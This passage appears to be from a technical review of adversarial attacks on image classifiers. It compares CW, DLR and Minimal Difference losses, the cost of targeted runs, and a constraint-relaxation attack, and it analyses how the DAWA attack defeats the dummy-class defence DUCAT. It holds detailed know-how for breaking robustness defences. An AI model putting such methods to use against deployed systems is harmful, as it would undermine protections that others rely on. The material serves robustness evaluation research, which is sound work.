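In all the attacks above, any misclassification counts as a success, regardless of which class the run targeted. If only the target class counts, it must score higher than every other class.

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, found that the CW loss can fail to reach a target class because it lowers the score of only one competing class at a time. In an APGD run on a CIFAR-10 image with class 7 as the target, the highest score alternated between classes 8 and 9. Each time the attack lowered one, the other rose, and class 7 never had the highest score.

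To see how common this was, they attacked 512 images at 320 budgets. For 226 images on an MMA network and 265 on a network with fast adversarial training, there was at least one budget at which the prediction switched to the same class ten or more times. This shows that switching is common across a wide range of budgets, but it doesn't show how often switching makes an attack fail.

Their Minimal Difference (MD) loss adds up the leads of all the classes that are ahead of the target:

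MD(x, t) = Σ_i max( z_i + δ − z_t, 0 )

The attack minimises this sum. Lin and colleagues added the constant δ = 10^−15 so that a tie with the target would still count. In single precision, adding δ to a logit of ordinary size has no effect, but exact ties should be rare.

The following example compares the gradients of the four targeted losses. The logits are (3, 2.9, 1, 0.5), the first class is the true class, and the third is the target. A positive weight means the attack lowers that logit. The DLR weights are multiplied by a constant to make them whole numbers.

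| Loss | True class | Second class | Target | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy toward the target | 0.47 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.04 |
| CW | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Targeted DLR | 1 | 0 | −5 | 4 |
| MD | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

CW gives no weight to the second class until that class overtakes the first. Targeted DLR also gives it no weight, although it is well ahead of the target, and instead lowers the fourth class, which is not keeping the target from first place. Cross-entropy lowers both leading classes, much as MD does. On a network with larger logits, however, cross-entropy would mainly lower the first class, while MD would still give both the same weight. Lin and colleagues demonstrate the problem only for CW, so the comparison with the other two losses is based on the formulas.

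The losses were tested with 100 iterations of APGD on seven CIFAR-10 defences and two ImageNet networks. Each CIFAR-10 image had one random target and 20 random starts, and each ImageNet image had five targets and five starts. Among the older losses, CW did best on six of the seven CIFAR-10 networks and on ImageNet. MD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples than the older losses, depending on the dataset and network, and took no longer to run.

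These percentages are relative. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the weakest attack succeeded on about 900 to 2,300 of the 10,000 images, so a 4% increase would add fewer than 100 images. The largest gains were on ImageNet, where hundreds of classes may initially score higher than a random target.

The MD loss is less useful when any error counts as success. In the example, lowering the second class's score would work against the attacker, because that class is close to overtaking the true one. Lin and colleagues use a clamped CW loss, not MD, for the untargeted version of their attack.

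### The price of targeted runs

Each gradient step takes a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradient, so nine targeted runs take up to nine times as much computation as one untargeted run. In practice the ratio is lower, because images are not attacked again once an attack on them succeeds. Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured a ratio of about seven for one CIFAR-10 network. Compared with an untargeted attack with five restarts, the ratio was only about 1.7 on most of the networks they tested this way.

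Across the 12 networks tested, targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.9 points more than untargeted DLR. The untargeted Variant A+ achieved about 84% of this extra reduction. On a large CIFAR-10 network, Variant A+ lowered robust accuracy to 70.74% in 1,372 seconds, while targeted DLR took 9,897 seconds to reach 70.73%. A better starting point can therefore replace most of the targeted runs, at least on these networks, which do not include the defences where targeting helped most.

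Switching losses during a run also requires no extra computation. When Antoniou and colleagues switched from cross-entropy to DLR, robust accuracy was on average 1.39 points lower than with the better of the two losses alone.

*Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents an attack that reportedly beats AutoAttack with a fraction of the computation. It first runs PGD to rank the wrong classes and then targets the most likely few, as the Minimum-Margin attack does. Unlike that attack, it lets the search temporarily leave the permitted set. With a budget of 8/255, the image may at first move up to 12/255 from the original. After ten steps, the attack restores the ordinary budget, and ten steps later it briefly tightens it to 4/255. The cycle then repeats with smaller changes to the budget. At every step, the attack also checks a copy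 of the image clipped to the original budget, so every success it records is valid.

The attack uses a margin loss without DLR's divisor. Its update follows the gradient of L(x, y) − L(x, t), where L(x, c) is the margin loss for class c. When the true class y has the highest logit and the target t has the second highest, this expression equals 2(z_t − z_y), which gives the same sign steps as CW. If another class m has the second-highest logit, the expression equals z_t + z_m − 2z_y, so the attack raises the logits of both t and m.

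Pan and colleagues report that their attack has a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 defended networks and uses, on average, 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The next table gives the average number of passes per image on one CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10.

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
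| APGD on cross-entropy | 70.36 | 378 | 378 |
| APGD on DLR, as in AutoAttack | 67.78 | 649 | 642 |
| FAB | 68.26 | 1,299 | 639 |
| Square Attack | 74.05 | 3,873 | 0 |
| AutoAttack | 67.73 | 5,344 | 1,322 |
| Constraint relaxation | 67.55 | 104 | 62 |

Square Attack accounts for much of AutoAttack's computation but adds little on this network. APGD on DLR alone came within 0.05 points of the full ensemble. Constraint relaxation still used only about a sixth as many forward passes and a tenth as many backward passes as that single attack.

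The saving probably comes mostly from giving up early on difficult images. After the first attempt, the attack continues only with images that are already close to being misclassified. About two thirds of the images survive the attack, and running all 150 steps toward just one target for each of them would average about 101 backward passes per test image. The reported average is 62, so the attack must stop early on many of them.

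The higher success rate appears to come from the search rather than the loss. Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation from their attack on six networks and changed nothing else. Robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points, and the attack no longer beat AutoAttack on any network, tying on one and doing up to 0.09 points worse on the others. They did not try DLR in the same search, so the effect of the loss remains untested. When they added relaxation to the APGD attacks in AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on two networks, which suggests that the benefit of relaxation depends on the rest of the search.

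The improvement over AutoAttack is small, but chance doesn't fully explain it. On the network in the table, constraint relaxation succeeded on 18 test images where AutoAttack had failed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 random seeds, and it failed on 10 of them with every seed.

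## A defence with added dummy classes

In the attacks described so far, the scores in the loss determine the predicted class, so a positive CW loss always means an error. This is not true of DUCAT (Dummy Classes-based Adversarial Training), a defence that Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024). DUCAT doubles the number of outputs and converts half of the possible predictions into other labels. AutoAttack left robust accuracy above 56% on a CIFAR-10 network with this defence, but a March 2026 attack designed for the extra outputs reduced it to below 30%.

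### Training and prediction

Wang and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 10-step PGD. For more than 80% of the test images, the attack either failed on all four networks or succeeded on all four, and for up to 40% it always succeeded. Wang and colleagues concluded that requiring a network to put an image and its perturbed version in the same class is too strict. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that some images are hard for any network of this kind.

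With K real classes, a DUCAT network has 2K outputs, and output k + K is the dummy class paired with class k. The default training labels for an image of class y are:

- clean image: 0.75 on class y and 0.25 on its dummy
- perturbed image: 1 on the dummy

The training loss is the average of the two cross-entropies:

½ (−0.75 log p_y(x) − 0.25 log p_{y+K}(x)) + ½ (−log p_{y+K}(x'))

Here x is the clean image and x' is the perturbed one. On CIFAR-10, these labels replace the ordinary ones only at epoch 105 of 130. The clean part of the loss is lowest when the true class is three times as probable as its dummy, so that its logit is higher by log 3, or about 1.1.

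At test time, a prediction of k + K becomes k. This amounts to giving each real class a final score, the larger of its two logits, and choosing the class with the highest:

s_k = max(z_k, z_{k+K})

The labels for clean examples need to keep a weight of 0.25 on the dummy class. When Wang and colleagues put all the weight on the real class, the network did very well against 10-step PGD, the attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. With the default labels, DUCAT raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 from 82.92% to 88.81% and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

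### A boundary that does not change the label

In a DUCAT network, the class with the second-highest logit is usually the paired dummy, because training keeps the dummy's logit only about 1.1 below the true class's on clean images. Raising the dummy's logit above the true class's makes the CW loss positive but leaves the final label unchanged.

A model with two real classes, A and B, and their dummies, A′ and B′, shows the problem. The true class is A. The attacker controls a number t between −1 and 1, starting at 0, and the logits are

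z_A = 3, z_B = 1 − 3t, z_A′ = 2 + 2t, z_B′ = −t

| t | A | B | A′ | B′ | Final label | CW on all four outputs | CW on final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | A | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 | A | 1 | −5 |

PGD on the ordinary CW loss moves right, because A′ is the runner-up and its logit rises with t. At t = 1 the loss is positive, but the label is still A. The adversarial examples lie to the left, below t = −2/3, so the search has moved away from them, and B's final score now trails A's by 5 instead of 2. PGD on the DLR loss also moves right.

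Applying the same CW formula to the final scores gives

CW(s, y) = max_{i≠y} s_i − s_y

At t = 0 this is z_B − z_A, which increases to the left, so PGD reaches t = −1 and causes an error. The gradient weights at t = 0 show how each loss chooses its direction:

| Loss | A | B | A′ | B′ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.356 | 0.087 | 0.237 | 0.032 | right |
| CW on all four outputs | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | right |
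| CW on final scores | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| DAWA, with c = 1 | −0.087 | 0.087 | −0.032 | 0.032 | left |

Cross-entropy also fails here, but it gives some weight to B. With the ordinary CW loss, B's logit can rise only as a side effect while A′ is the runner-up. The formulas are therefore a reason to expect CW to do worse than cross-entropy on DUCAT.

### The DAWA loss

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, start from the condition for a real error. Some logit outside the true class's pair must exceed both logits in the pair:

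max(z_y, z_{y+K}) − max_{i∉{y, y+K}} z_i < 0

Their loss combines two cross-entropies, one for each member of the pair:

DAWA(x, y) = α · CE(z/Δ, y) + (1 − α) · CE(z/Δ, y + K)

The first term lowers the probability of the true class, and the second lowers that of its dummy. Dividing by Δ, the gap between the two largest logits, is the rescaling from MIFPE. The weight α depends on which member is ahead:

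α = 1 / (1 + e^{−c(z_y − z_{y+K})})

The constant c sets how sharply the attack concentrates on the leading member. The code treats both α and Δ as constants when it computes the gradient.

The targeted version applies the same two terms, with a minus sign, to a wrong class and its dummy. It raises both, since predicting either one produces the wrong label.

DAWA starts from a random point and takes sign steps with momentum and a step size that shrinks along a cosine curve. It stops as soon as the error condition holds. An untargeted run takes up to 100 steps. The combined untargeted and targeted version takes up to 1,000, which on CIFAR-10 covers one untargeted run and a 100-step run toward each of the nine wrong classes.

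### Results on DUCAT networks

Yu and colleagues give two sets of robust accuracy figures for the same defence, PGD adversarial training with DUCAT on CIFAR-10, under an l-infinity budget of 8/255. One set accompanies the paper's opening chart and the other is in its main results table. The table below gives both in per cent.

| Attack | Steps | Opening chart | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 100 | 71.72 | 73.03 |
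| MIFPE | 100 | 63.10 | 65.14 |
| PGD | 100 | 60.64 | 62.71 |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 56.80 | 58.61 |
| DAWA, untargeted | 100 | 35.60 | 32.01 |
| DAWA, untargeted and targeted | 1,000 | 26.42 | 29.52 |

CW is the weakest attack in both sets, and DAWA is the strongest by a wide margin. The paper does not explain why the figures differ. In the main results, the clean, PGD and AutoAttack figures for all six defences match those of Wang and colleagues to two decimal places. Yu and colleagues probably copied them, because the originals are averages over three training runs and a new experiment would be very unlikely to reproduce them exactly. If so, the DAWA and AutoAttack figures come from different runs and perhaps from different trained networks. That could explain a gap of a few points between them, but not one of 27.

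The comparison between MIFPE and DAWA is more controlled because both use the same rescaling, step schedule, momentum and number of steps. DAWA adds a term for the dummy class and the weight α, which lowered robust accuracy from 65.14% to 32.01%. Neither figure appears in the DUCAT paper. DAWA needed only three steps to do better than AutoAttack's final result.

The same pattern holds for the other five defences. Two use MART and two use Consistency-AT, which trains the network to give similar predictions after attacks on two altered copies of an image. The last column shows the robust accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for the same training method without DUCAT.

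| Training with DUCAT | PGD | CW | MIFPE | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps | AutoAttack, without DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MART | 57.81 | 58.23 | 56.76 | 50.18 | 40.65 | 39.83 | 46.70 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency-AT | 63.80 | 74.90 | 66.59 | 57.18 | 34.04 | 31.32 | 47.72 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 29.56 | 48.60 | 28.54 | 25.20 | 16.56 | 10.55 | 25.02 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 34.32 | 29.66 | 29.44 | 27.44 | 20.92 | 17.33 | 25.00 |
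| CIFAR-100, Consistency-AT | 30.73 | 49.95 | 30.30 | 25.66 | 19.16 | 14.21 | 25.39 |

CW was the weakest attack on five of the six defences. The exception was MART on CIFAR-100, where PGD did worse.

On all six, DAWA's 1,000-step version reduced robust accuracy below that of the same training method without DUCAT. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, the figures are 29.52% with DUCAT and 46.74% without. DUCAT therefore seems to have raised clean accuracy by reducing robustness, the trade-off it was meant to ease.

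Yu and colleagues attribute the failure of the older attacks to images that end up in the paired dummy class. Counting these images would be the most direct test of that explanation, but they do not report how often this happened. They say AutoAttack has a further problem because it records a dummy prediction as a success. Since it does not attack an image again after a success, it would abandon many images whose final label had not changed.

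### The formula or the outputs

DAWA is closer to an ordinary loss than it looks. If c equals 1/Δ, its gradient is exactly the gradient of

−log(p_y + p_{y+K})

with the probabilities computed from the rescaled logits. This is plain cross-entropy after adding up the probabilities of each pair. In the four-output model, Δ is 1 at the start, so the DAWA row with c = 1 shows this gradient. The identity follows from the formulas, and it suggests that DAWA's strength comes from using the right outputs and not from a new kind of loss.

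Experiments on an earlier defence support this. Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, also doubled the number of classes and took the larger output in each pair as the final score. They ran AutoAttack with its standard losses under three assumptions about what the attacker knows. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Attacker | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
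|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the merging of pairs | 50.31 | 23.16 | 56.60 |
| Guesses how the defender merges them | 47.82 | 20.87 | 48.58 |
| Attacks through the actual merging rule | 40.08 | 18.17 | 40.49 |

Attacking the merged scores with existing losses lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 16 points. Levi and Kontorovich do not separate the contributions of cross-entropy and DLR, so the result does not show how much a margin loss alone would lower it.

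A plain CW loss on the final scores remains untested on DUCAT. It would be simple to try, because DAWA already computes this quantity, with the opposite sign, at every step to check for success. Judging by the formulas, the loss would avoid the trap but might not match DAWA. It lowers only the larger logit in the true pair, so the attack may alternate between the two logits, much as the targeted CW attack of Lin and colleagues alternated between competing classes.

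Yu and colleagues found a related effect when they varied c from 0.1 to 100. On the PGD-trained network, the attack was strongest at c of about 2 and weaker at 100, where α is practically 0 or 1. This is not quite a test of CW on the final scores, which never raises either member of the true pair. With α = 1, the DAWA loss is ordinary rescaled cross-entropy and still raises the paired dummy. In the four-output model, such an attack moves right until A and A′ tie at t = 0.5, then reverses as soon as A′ overtakes A.

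DAWA is also weak near such ties because, as with MIFPE, a small Δ leaves the lower-ranked logits almost no weight. Suppose the logits of A, B, A′ and B′ are 3, 1, 2.9 and 0. With c = 1, the weights on A and A′ are 0.21 and −0.21, so the attack raises the true class's logit and barely affects B's. Setting c to 1/Δ at each step would correct the balance between the pair and the other classes.

Carlini and Wagner's original targeted objective also avoids this problem if the target is a wrong real class. It compares the target with every other output, including the true class's dummy, so reaching the target guarantees a real error. A positive targeted DLR value no longer guarantees an error, because the paired dummy may still score highest. Both points support the view that the CW formula is sound and that the untargeted attack failed because it counted the paired dummy as a wrong class.

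### What the attacker may know

Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that a white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the rule that converts dummy predictions, because the rule is not part of the network. A defender could also shuffle the pairs, so the attacker would have to infer them from queries.

This would be weak protection, because the clean training labels put 0.25 on the paired dummy, so the second-highest output on a clean image should usually be that dummy. An attacker who has the network could recover all the pairs from a few images of each class. Levi and Kontorovich likewise consider it unrealistic for an attacker to have full knowledge of the merging rule, but they use such an attacker for their main results.

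Wang and colleagues also tested whether targeted attacks could get round the defence. They ran 10-step PGD toward one random wrong class per image. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 70.23% with real classes as targets and 70.77% with dummy classes, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack. They concluded that untargeted attacks are the greater danger.

Attacking toward one random target is a much weaker test than attacking toward every wrong class, but the results already suggested a weakness in DUCAT. The attack toward real classes lowered accuracy from its clean value by 18.6 points with DUCAT but by only 9.9 points without it, so the network with DUCAT was more vulnerable to an attack that targeted a real class instead of the paired dummy.

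The training attack may be part of the reason. Levi and Kontorovich warned that untargeted PGD can drift toward the paired class during training, and they used random targets outside the pair to prevent this. DUCAT trains with untargeted PGD. The formula for its training attack includes only the real classes, but the pseudocode applies the attack to the doubled network. If the attack used all the outputs, it would have pushed many training examples toward the dummy class instead of other real classes, and the network would have had little training against misclassification into those real classes.

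As of October 2026, the DUCAT group does not appear to have replied publicly to DAWA, and no third group appears to have evaluated DUCAT. An independent test could run AutoAttack on DUCAT's final scores to measure how much of DAWA's advantage remains once the standard losses use the right outputs.
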